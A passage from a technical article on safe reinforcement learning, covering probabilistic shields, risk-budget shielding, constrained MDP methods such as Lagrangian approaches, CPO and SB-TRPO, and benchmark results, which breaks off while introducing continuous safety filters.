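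In the two-branch example, the fatal action uses up exactly the budget of 0.5 in either branch, so the optimistic shield allows it in both branches and the pessimistic shield allows it in neither.

Heck and colleagues prove that the pessimistic shield is always safe and that the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy. They also prove that the optimistic shield is safe in a weaker sense, in that a safe policy could have made the choices it allows in any single run. The pessimistic shield has a weaker guarantee against interference, which is that it blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices up to that point.

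### Saturated shields

Some safe shields allow much more than the pessimistic one. A safe shield is saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the two-branch example, a saturated shield can allow the fatal action with probability up to $p$ in the left branch and up to $1-p$ in the right branch, for any $p$ between 0 and 1. Each value of $p$ gives a different saturated shield, and none of them allows everything that another allows. The designer therefore has to choose between them, as with the two permissive policies in the storm example.

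Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but for models with loops their proof gives no way to compute one. Instead, they build up a shield from a log of what an agent has tried to do:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log, which consists of the record of a run up to some point and the choice that the agent proposed there.
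3. Calculate the highest probability of failure that any agent could have if the shield also allowed this choice after this record.
4. Keep the addition if that probability is within the threshold. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 2.

The calculation in step 3 works backwards from the ends of the logged runs. For a record $h$ that ends in state $s$, the worst-case risk is

$$V(h) = \max\Bigl\{\, V_{\min}(s),\; \max_{d \text{ allowed after } h}\; \sum_{a} d(a) \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V(h,d,a,s') \Bigr\}$$

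where $(h,d,a,s')$ is the record one step later. Beyond the logged runs, the shield allows only the safest actions, so there the risk is simply $V_{\min}$.

For the drone and the bridges, the shield can allow the drone to fly under the first bridge, which brings the worst-case risk to 0.19. It can also allow flying under the second bridge after flying over the first, without raising that risk. It has to block flying under the second after flying under the first, because the risk would be 0.271. The shield therefore lets the drone fly under either of the first two bridges but not both. A shield without memory would have to fix in advance which of the two bridges the drone may fly under.

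The order of the log can affect which actions the shield allows. In the two-branch example, the shield allows whichever fatal action comes first in the log and rejects the other. A useless risk early in the log can therefore use up the allowance for a useful one later. Heck and colleagues suggest putting another shield in front to filter the early entries. For the choices in the log, the finished shield makes the same decisions as some saturated shield, but which one depends on the order.

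### Why the shield must not change during a run

The online version of the shield grows while the agent works, so it requires no log. After each run, it applies the same check to the choices the agent proposed. The shield therefore blocks a new risk the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it from the next run on.

Making the check at once and letting the agent proceed can make failure certain, although it would seem more efficient. In the two-branch example, suppose an agent plans to take the fatal action in both branches, and the shield still allows only the safe ones. If chance sends the agent left, the shield checks the fatal action there, finds a worst case of 0.5, adds the action and lets the agent take it. The same happens if chance sends it right, so the agent always fails. Both of the enlarged shields are safe, but chance determines which one the agent gets, and it is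 always the one that permits the fatal action in the branch the agent has reached.

If the shield changes only between runs, it blocks the fatal action in the first run. Suppose that run went left. From the second run on, the agent may take the fatal action on the left, but the shield will always block it on the right. In each run, the probability of failure is at most 0.5.

### How much the new shields allow

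Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models, which range from a corridor with 15 states to a drone delivery task with 87,000. On each model, they ran a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that chose at random. The table shows results for the greedy agent on the smaller of two drone tasks, which has 1,859 states. Without a shield, this agent fails with probability 0.24. The percentages are the shares of the agent's choices that each shield allowed in the first 50 steps of a run.

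| Shield | Proven safe? | Allowed, threshold 0.01 | Allowed, threshold 0.05 | Allowed, threshold 0.2 | Probability of failure, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (safest actions only) | yes | 20.7% | 20.7% | 20.7% | 0 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 20.7% | 20.7% | 20.7% | 0 |
| Built from a log, without memory | yes | 20.8% | 20.8% | 23.9% | 0.054 |
| Online | yes | 21.4% | 25.4% | 53.8% | 0.160 |
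| Built from a log (offline) | yes | 21.8% | 25.9% | 65.6% | 0.200 |
| Additive δ-shield | no | 21.1% | 21.1% | 100% | 0.240 |
| Optimistic | no | 59.1% | 81.3% | 100% | 0.242 |

The additive δ-shield limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest possible risk, whereas the original δ-shield limits their ratio. With a threshold of 0.2, the additive shield allowed every action, and the agent failed more often than the threshold permits. The optimistic shield did much worse at the lowest threshold, 0.01, where the agent failed with probability 0.161. The pessimistic shield was safe but useless here, because it allowed no more actions than the classical shield.

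Heck and colleagues built the offline shield from a million steps of the agent's behaviour. At a threshold of 0.2, it used all of the permitted risk and allowed about three times as many choices as the classical shield. At 0.01, it gained only about one percentage point. A designer who accepts only a small risk of failure may therefore gain little from the extra computation on a task like this one.

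The offline shield allows a choice only after a history that appears in the log, which can make it too strict. The timid agent on the same task fails with probability 0.014 without any shield, far below 0.2. The offline shield still blocked about 15% of the agent's choices, probably because even a million steps didn't cover all the histories. A shield without memory generalises faster, since a choice it has allowed once in a state remains allowed on every later visit. In a model of a battery-powered device with a random agent and a threshold of 0.05, the shield without memory allowed 98.9% of choices, compared with 84.1% for the offline shield.

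Proving a shield safe doesn't always make it less permissive, and a shield without a proof can still be safe in practice. On the larger drone task, with the greedy agent and a threshold of 0.2, the additive δ-shield allowed 91.5% of choices and kept the failure probability at 0.139. The offline shield allowed 74.3%. But the designer would have to check the δ-shield with this particular agent, and the check would no longer hold once the agent learned something new.

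The failure probabilities for the online and optimistic shields come from simulated runs of 50 steps, so they can be too low for tasks in which failure often comes later. On the smaller drone task, the random agent eventually fails with probability 0.962, but the simulations recorded a failure probability of only about 0.27 with an optimistic shield that blocked almost nothing. This limitation matters less for the online shield, because its safety has been proved.

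The online shield was fast enough to be practical, handling at least 700 decisions per second with runs of 50 steps, including simulation time. On the smaller drone task, this fell to about 300 with runs of 200 steps, because the records grow longer.

All of these tests measure how many of a finished agent's choices a shield allows, not how much reward the agent earns. Heck and colleagues also didn't train any agents under the shields. An agent may earn very little if the shield interrupts its plan at every other step, even though half of its choices pass. Another agent may lose no reward because it can find an equally good policy among the allowed choices.

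### Letting the agent divide the risk

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead lets the agent choose where to take the permitted risk. The method adds a number $q$ to the state, which is the highest probability of failure the agent is still allowed from that point on. At the start of a run, $q$ equals the threshold.

At each step, the agent chooses a probability $d(a)$ for each action and declares a budget $q(s')$ for each state $s'$ that may follow. The shield accepts only combinations that meet two conditions:

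$$\sum_{a} d(a) \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, q(s') \;\le\; q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge V_{\min}(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

The first condition requires that the declared budgets not exceed the current budget $q$ on average. The second stops the agent from declaring a budget it couldn't keep to even by acting as safely as possible from then on. $V_{\min}$ is 1 for a bad state, so the agent has to budget 1 for it. When the environment moves to a state $s'$, the budget declared for $s'$ becomes the new $q$.

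In the two-branch example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can declare 1 for the left branch and 0 for the right, which average 0.5. It may then take the fatal action on the left but must take the safe one on the right. It can also declare 0 and 1, or it can declare 0.5 and 0.5, which lets it take the fatal action with probability up to 0.5 in each branch. Every way of dividing the budget corresponds to one of the saturated shields above, so the agent can choose among them, whereas in Heck and colleagues' method the order of the log determines which one results.

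In the storm example, the drone can take route a and declare a budget of 0.5 for the storm, or take route b and declare 0.6, which is enough to fly on every time. This allows all three safe deterministic policies. The designer no longer has to choose between two permissive policies in advance, because the agent can divide the risk after learning the value of each route.

### How this fits with the impossibility theorem

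If the agent declares, at every step, its policy's true risk from each following state, any policy that meets the threshold satisfies both conditions. The shield then never has to interfere with a safe policy and still stops every unsafe one. This looks like the combination that Heck and colleagues proved impossible.

The two results are compatible because the shields have different information. In the theorem, the shield receives only what the agent proposes to do now. With a risk budget, the agent must also make commitments about states it may never visit. In the two-branch example, the declaration of 1 and 0 limits what the agent would have done on the right, and the record of a left run contains no such limit.

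The guarantee holds even if the agent's declarations are dishonest or unwise. If an agent declares 0 for the right branch and then proposes the fatal action there, the shield blocks it. A poor division of the budget reduces the agent's reward but doesn't raise the probability of failure above the threshold.

Unlike ordinary shields, this method does not work with every agent. A finished policy that only outputs actions can't use a risk budget unless someone calculates its risk from every state and supplies the declarations. That requires access to the whole policy, which would already have been enough to avoid the impossibility.

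### What the risk budget guarantees

Safety follows from the same averaging argument as for the safe sets of Junges and colleagues, with the budget in place of their risk numbers. The paper's theorem covers policies that depend only on the state and the current budget, but the argument also works if the agent changes its policy during a run, because the budget carries over the risk already assigned. The agent can therefore learn safely during a run, although changing Heck and colleagues' shield during a run can be unsafe.

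The second theorem shows that if the shield uses the exact values of $V_{\min}$, the best policy with a risk budget earns as much reward as the best safe policy of any kind, including policies with memory. A policy may need memory because the reward is discounted while the probability of failure is not, so the best way to act in a state may depend on how the run got there. The budget provides this memory in a single number, and the enlarged model always has a best policy that depends only on the state and the budget.

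Programs compute $V_{\min}$ approximately. The usual algorithm starts from zero outside the bad states and approaches the true values from below, so it underestimates the risk if it stops early. The agent could then declare a risk budget that no policy can keep. The shielding method therefore uses algorithms that also give an upper bound, and requires every state to have an action that doesn't raise this bound on average, so the agent always has an allowed action. A slightly high bound excludes some safe policies, but the lost reward shrinks to zero as the bound approaches $V_{\min}$, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

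These theorems guarantee safety from the first run, but they don't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy. The learner has to choose a budget for each possible next state as well as an action, which makes its problem harder. The designer also has to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but not the rewards.

### Training with a risk budget

The experiments combined the shield with PPO, the neural-network algorithm that Pranger and Könighofer also used. They covered six tasks, with between 81 and more than 100,000 states, and set thresholds on the probability of failure from 0.001 to 0.05 per run. The comparison included PPO without a shield and two algorithms for constrained optimisation, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which learn during training to keep failures within a limit.

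In one task, the agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with a lake of lava in the middle, and the shield's threshold was 0.01. The unshielded agent almost immediately learned to go straight ahead, at the risk of falling in. The shielded agent took much longer because it had to find a bridge over the lava or, in another version, a way around it. It eventually earned almost the full reward in both versions. On the other tasks, it learned only slightly more slowly than the unshielded agent.

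A bad state can also represent overuse of an action rather than a physical accident. In another task, the agent had to keep a video buffer filled and could download packets quickly or slowly. A state was bad if the agent had used the fast option more than 20 times in 40 steps, and the threshold was 0.001. Safety and reward conflicted because slow downloads let the buffer run empty. The shielded agent improved but still lost some reward.

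The largest task was a version of PAC-MAN with one ghost. The shield's model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. This shield limited the probability of capture to 0.01 over the whole game, whereas the δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead.

The shielded agents stayed within the threshold throughout training on every task. The threshold applies to each run, so on a small grid task with a threshold of 0.05, the guarantee would still allow 12 or 13 failures on average in the first 250 training runs.

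PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the safety limit, but earned clearly less reward than the shielded agent. In another test, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* raised the threshold to 0.5 to make the tasks easier for them. CPO then solved two of the tasks, far more slowly than the shielded agent, while PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on either. On three of the grid tasks, neither algorithm converged within a million steps. Each result comes from only three training runs. The comparison also favours the shield, which had the transition probabilities from the start, while the other two algorithms had to learn about the dangers by encountering them.

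Unlike the tests by Heck and colleagues, these experiments show how much reward an agent can earn when it trains under a shield that bounds the probability of failure. Neither set of experiments compares the two methods. *ProSh*, by Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, has since extended the risk budget to agents that learn without a model and whose safety requirement is a limit on cost.

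## Constrained optimisation: a bound on expected cost

Most of the methods so far use a model of the environment to work out which actions are safe. An agent without a model can still measure how much harm it causes on average, and change its policy when the average is too high. Constrained optimisation methods maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. The cost is a second number that the agent receives with the reward after each action, such as 1 for every step in a forbidden zone.

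### A linear programme over visits

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost function $c(s,a) \ge 0$ and a limit $d$. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. If $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost under a policy $\pi$, the task is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

A designer can add more cost functions, each with its own limit.

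A designer who knows the transition probabilities and the rewards can solve this as a linear programme, by optimising how often the agent takes each action instead of the policy itself. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes $a$ in $s$, where a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* minimise one cost under a limit on another. With a reward to maximise instead, their programme is

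$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The last line balances the visits to each state $s$. The agent either started in $s$, with probability $\rho(s)$, or arrived from some state one step earlier. Every $x$ that satisfies this line corresponds to a policy that takes $a$ in $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

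### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Suppose a machine has one state and two speeds. Each step gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 if the machine runs fast, or a reward of 4 and no cost if it runs slowly. The average cost per step may not exceed 0.2. Always running fast would exceed this limit, while always running slowly would give an average reward of 4. The best policy runs fast 20% of the time, which brings the average cost to the limit and gives an average reward of $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$.

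A policy that always takes the same action in the same state cannot do this. A machine with a memory could run fast on every fifth step without randomness, but a policy that sees only the current state has to choose at random.

The agent doesn't need much randomness. If a linear programme has an optimum, it has one with at most as many positive variables as constraints, not counting the requirement that $x$ be non-negative. This programme has one constraint per state plus one for the cost. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, so at most one state can have two. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a general version for discounted rewards: with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple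 Constraints* shows that with $K$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states.

### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. It introduces a number $\nu \ge 0$, the multiplier, and looks for a policy that maximises

$$L(\pi,\nu) = J_r(\pi) - \nu\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

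For a fixed $\nu$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \nu c$. The penalty methods described at the start of this article also subtract a multiple of the cost, but there the designer has to guess the multiple. Here the algorithm adjusts it in a loop:

1. Improve the policy for the reward $r - \nu c$ with any learning algorithm.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost $J_c$.
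3. Set $\nu \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \nu + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size, and return to step 1.

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the agent's cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. PPO-Lagrangian, which the risk-budget experiments used as a comparison, is this loop with PPO as the learning algorithm.

In the machine example, running fast is worth $10 - \nu$ and running slowly is worth 4, so the two are equal when $\nu = 6$. This is the correct value of $\nu$, because the maximum of $L$ is then $4 + 6 \times 0.2 = 5.2$, the same as the optimum. It is also the gain per unit increase in the limit, so raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 would earn $6 \times 0.1 = 0.6$ more.

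But the correct penalty doesn't determine how often the machine should run fast. At a penalty of 6, every mixture of the two speeds is equally good. If the penalty is slightly lower, it is best to always run fast, and if it is slightly higher, it is best to always run slowly.

Suppose the learner picks the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, with $\alpha = 1$ and an initial multiplier of 0.1. It runs the machine fast for the first eight rounds, at five times the permitted cost, until the multiplier reaches 6.5. Three slow rounds then lower it to 5.9. From there, one fast round raises the multiplier to 6.7 and four slow rounds, each lowering it by 0.2, return it to 5.9, and this cycle repeats forever. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, which makes the oscillation smoother but doesn't always prevent it.

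Over each cycle the machine runs fast in one round out of five, so its average reward is 5.2 and its average cost is 0.2. The average over all rounds is therefore close to optimal, although none of the individual policies is. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for such methods cover only the mixture of all these policies. To use the mixture, an engineer would have to store every policy from training and pick one at random, which in this example gives about a one-in-five chance of deploying the policy that always runs fast.

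### Making the last policy safe

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) found in an experiment that a standard Lagrangian method's final policy violated the constraint because the method oscillated. The final policies of two modified versions met the constraint, although one earned slightly less reward.

One common remedy is to reward the policy for being random. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The best policy for each price is then unique and changes smoothly with the price. If the bonus has a weight of 0.5 in the machine example, the best policy runs fast with probability

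$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(\nu - 6)/0.5}}$$

which equals 20% at a price of about 6.69. The learner can now settle at that price and deploy a single policy. In larger problems, the bonus costs some reward because it also favours randomness where none is useful.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that a method of this type converges with any number of constraints, given the exact value of each policy. Lu and colleagues removed an assumption used in many earlier proofs, that a run could start in any state. Their fastest single-loop method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ policy updates to reach an error of $\epsilon$ in both reward and cost, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. It would take about a thousand times as many with an earlier method that also avoided the assumption, which needed on the order of $1/\epsilon^{10}$ updates.

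All these results concern the policy at the end of training. The machine's first eight rounds would break the limit just as badly.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy within the cost limit during training, including neural network policies. CPO makes only small changes to the policy so that it can use data from the current policy to predict the cost of the next one.

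The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$, which is the extra cost of taking $a$ in $s$ compared with what the current policy would incur from there on average. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the same for reward. Given the current policy $\pi_k$, the ideal update chooses a new policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[A_r(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[A_c(s,a)] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi,\pi_k) \le \kappa$$

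The averages are over the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new one would take there. $D$ measures how far the action probabilities have moved, and $\kappa$ is the largest move allowed. In practice, each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost and the directions in which reward and cost change fastest.
2. Replace the problem with a simpler one, in which reward and cost change linearly with the network's parameters.
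3. Solve this for the best step. The solution includes a new multiplier, calculated from scratch each time.
4. If no small step meets the limit, take one that only lowers the cost, and ignore the reward.
5. Shorten the step until the estimates from the data satisfy the constraints.

This method differs from the Lagrangian method mainly in that it calculates the multiplier from scratch each round. The Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from round to round and may need many rounds to correct it.

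Achiam and colleagues prove that if the update is exact, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, for example, the last term is 1,400 times $\varepsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound has no force unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm also relies on a linear approximation and a finite sample of runs, which the bound doesn't cover. Achiam and colleagues describe an update that would satisfy the constraint exactly, but its steps would be too small to be useful.

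In their 2017 experiments, simulated robots had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. Starting the Lagrangian method with a multiplier of 1,000 kept it safe but cut its reward substantially. A fixed penalty did even worse for a four-legged robot running in a circle. With a penalty of 1, costs were very high, and with a penalty of 5, the robot never learned to earn any reward.

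When the cost limit is zero, CPO's fourth step can keep it from reaching the best policy. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example in which the agent must enter a second state to earn any reward. One action there incurs a cost and the other doesn't, so the best policy enters and takes the harmless action. An untrained agent sometimes takes the costly action, and CPO reduces the cost partly by making the agent enter less often. It never raises the probability of entering above its initial value, even after the costly action has become rare. An agent that starts by entering half the time can therefore earn at most half of the possible reward.

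The SB-TRPO algorithm requires each step to achieve only a fixed fraction, such as 75%, of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. In finite MDPs, an exact version provably converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the highest reward among policies with that cost.

### Expected cost and the probability of failure

How much a bound on expected cost limits failures depends on how the designer defines cost. If the first failure costs 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of failure, so a limit of 0.1 is the same as a safety threshold of 0.1.

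If the agent can fail several times in a run, the expected number of failures $N$ is at least as large as the probability of failing at all:

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N]$$

A limit of 0.1 on the expected number of failures per run keeps the probability of failure at or below 0.1. A limit of 25, which is common in benchmarks, does not bound this probability, because it allows 25 failures in every run, or 2,500 in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest.

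A low probability of violation also doesn't guarantee a low expected cost. If each step in a forbidden zone has a cost of 1, an agent that enters the zone in only 1% of its runs but then stays there for 1,000 steps has an expected cost of 10.

Discounting weakens the bound further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the discounted cost, so an agent that is certain to fail at that step would satisfy a limit of 0.01. The designer can compensate for this if runs have at most $H$ steps, because a discounted cost of at most $d$ then limits the probability of failure to $d/\gamma^H$, which is $2.7d$ for 100 steps.

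The differences disappear when the bound is zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that the probability of incurring any cost is zero. As Wagner and colleagues note, this lets algorithms for constrained MDPs aim for complete safety. But an algorithm that learns from samples can't confirm that it has achieved it. For example, a policy that fails in 3% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

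A limit on average cost also lets an agent offset a bad step with good ones. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) rules this out by limiting the expected cost at each step separately. Whether that is better depends on the kind of harm. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that can briefly use a lot of energy without danger, as long as it doesn't drain its battery. A limit on each step would be needlessly strict for this drone.

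### Staying within the limit while learning

The theory of learning in constrained MDPs uses two totals over $K$ runs. The regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy within the limit, and the violation is the expected cost above the limit. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) credits Efroni and co-authors with the first methods that keep both totals to the order of $\sqrt{K}$. With a hundred times as many runs, each total grows only about tenfold, so the average per run approaches zero.

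The total violation depends on whether rounds below the limit can cancel rounds above it. In the machine's cycle, one fast round exceeds the limit by 0.8 and four slow rounds each fall 0.2 below it, so the total is zero if they cancel. If only the excesses count, the total keeps growing by 0.8 every five rounds. Stricter results bound the total excess.

Some algorithms avoid violations altogether but need a safe policy to start with. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) assumes the designer knows a policy whose expected cost is below the limit. Where the agent is unsure of costs and rewards, it assumes the worst about costs and the best about rewards, which encourages it to explore.

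Suppose the cost of running fast is unknown but at most 1, and running slowly is known to be safe. The machine first assumes a cost of 1, which allows it to run fast on 20% of its steps without exceeding the limit. If the true cost is 0.5, its estimate falls towards 0.5 as data accumulate, and the permitted share rises towards 40%. The machine never exceeds the limit, but it earns less than it could until it has learned the cost.

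The speed of learning depends on the margin $\xi$ between the safe policy's cost and the limit. If running slowly cost 0.19 instead of 0, the machine could at first run fast on only 1.2% of its steps, and would learn much more slowly. Kitamura and colleagues report that all existing algorithms with zero violation have regret proportional to $1/\xi$, and that nobody knows whether this is avoidable. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this by letting the agent learn a starting policy with a larger margin, while keeping every run within the limit.

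Kitamura and colleagues extended zero violation to models with very many states, provided that the value functions are linear in $m$ known features. For runs of $H$ steps, their regret is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\xi}\sqrt{m^5 H^8 K}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on $\xi$. With ten features, ten steps and a margin of 1, this falls below the largest loss possible, which is $H$ per run, only after about $10^{11}$ runs. Such bounds cover the worst case and are often far too pessimistic, but this one doesn't promise fast learning on a real robot.

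"Zero violation" here also means only that, with high probability, the policy used in every run has an expected cost within the limit. The actual cost of a single run can still be far above the limit.

A designer who trains in a simulator may only care about the final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows how much harder it is to guarantee that this policy has no violation than to allow a small one. For an error of $\varepsilon$ with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of runs is of the order

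$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ if a violation of } \varepsilon \text{ is acceptable,} \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \;\text{ if it is not}$$

where $\zeta$ measures how much room the limit leaves. With ten steps per run and $\zeta = 0.5$, the stricter guarantee takes about 400 times as many runs. The weaker one takes no more than learning without any constraint, up to logarithmic factors.

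*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* requires a safe policy to exist, but the agent doesn't have to know it. The tradeoff is that the agent may break the limit while it explores, though the proof bounds the total excess.

### Recent benchmark results

Researchers usually test these methods on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per run. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark that runs up to 200 times faster on graphics processors. They trained eight algorithms for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs for each combination.

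| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Share of tasks within the limit | Tasks won, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | adjusts a multiplier more responsively | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining cost allowance to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 71% | 8 |
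| FOCOPS | limits each step, much like CPO | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 58% | 3 |

An algorithm won a task if it earned the highest reward among those within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest but rarely earned a high reward, and no algorithm was best on every task. The ranking depends partly on tuning. On one task, changing one PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. When the agents learned from camera images, they earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.

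*SteinGate* (2026) reports the opposite for Lagrangian methods, whose cost stayed above the limit for long periods on Safety Gymnasium. CPO's cost was close to the limit or above it during training. The two studies use different tasks and settings, and Tomilin and colleagues report scores only for the final policy, which may be safe even if earlier ones were not.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an idea of how much the cost limit can reduce reward. On a running task with a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, PPO earned 6,583 without a constraint, while CPO earned 2,824 and PPO-Lagrangian 3,033. The paper's new algorithm, C3PO, finished within the limit on six of eight tasks and had average costs of 38 and 53 on the other two.

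Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and also counted the runs in which the agent incurred no cost. The table shows two of their seven tasks, both at the hardest level. In Car Circle, a car drives in circles within a boundary, and in Point Goal, a simple robot moves to a series of goals past hazards. CPO extends TRPO.

| Algorithm | Car Circle: reward | Average cost | Runs without cost | Point Goal: reward | Average cost | Runs without cost |
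|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 22 | 86% | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 18 | 81% | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 | 3.9 | 96% | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

On Point Goal, CPO had the most runs without cost but earned a negative reward. FOCOPS earned the highest reward but incurred a cost in two out of three runs. SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety better, but after 20 million training steps with a cost limit of zero, it still incurred a cost in about a third of its runs. This limit is a particular problem for Lagrangian methods because the cost can never fall below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If the multiplier rises too high, the agent stays overcautious.

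Wagner and colleagues also gave the other algorithms a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the algorithms used the extra allowance and became less safe, with hardly any gain in reward.

### What these methods gain by working without a model

Most of these methods need a safe place to train. Wagner and colleagues assume a simulator or another controlled setting, and they recommend further safeguards at deployment. A shield or a safety filter could provide these.

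In return, the designer only has to supply a number for each unwanted event, without writing down the transition probabilities or listing the states. The state of Wagner and colleagues' robots had up to 88 continuous measurements, and Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 102. A model with only ten values for each of 88 measurements would have $10^{88}$ states, far too many for any of the shields described earlier.

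An average is also the right measure for some kinds of harm, such as energy use and motor wear. These add up over time, so a little more on one day doesn't matter if there is less on the next.

The agent can also learn where using its cost allowance increases reward the most. Suppose the machine spends half its time in each of two rooms. Running fast has a cost of 1 per step in either room, but yields 6 more reward than running slowly in the first and 20 more in the second. An engineer who doesn't know this might split the limit of 0.2 evenly between the rooms, for an average gain of 2.6 per step. A learner with a single limit learns to run fast on 40% of its steps in the second room and never in the first, for an average gain of 4 per step.

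## Continuous actions: masking, replacing and projecting unsafe actions

CPO and similar algorithms control robots with continuous actions, such as motor forces, and continuous states, such as positions and speeds. Constrained optimisation can handle both but allows some failures, while the shields that rule out failure need a finite list of states. Control engineers had to protect such machines long before anyone trained them by reinforcement learning. Their counterpart of a shield is the safety filter, which describes the safe states by inequalities instead of a list. The filters in this section have a safety threshold of zero.

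### Stopping before a wall

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. Its state consists of its speed $v$ and the gap $d$ to the wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most $b = 5$ m/s². It needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop, so it can avoid the wall exactly when

$$v^2 \le 2bd$$

At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop. It is safe with a gap of 12 metres, but with a gap of 9 metres it will crash whatever the driver does.

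The states that satisfy this inequality form a controlled-invariant set, meaning the agent can stay inside it forever by choosing suitable actions. At the edge of the set, full braking keeps the car inside. Every state outside the set leads to a crash, so this is the maximal safe set. It is the continuous counterpart of the set $W$ in the safety game.

There are also smaller controlled-invariant sets. A designer who assumes only 3 m/s² of braking, because the road may be wet, gets $v^2 \le 6d$, which excludes a car travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 12 metres. Another set contains only the states in which the car is stationary. An agent that stays in any of these sets never crashes, but an agent restricted to the stationary states can never move.

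To find the allowed actions, suppose the agent picks a new acceleration $a$ every 0.1 seconds. Starting from 10 m/s and 12 metres, the car's speed after one step is $10 + 0.1a$ and the gap is $11 - 0.005a$. The car is still in the safe set if

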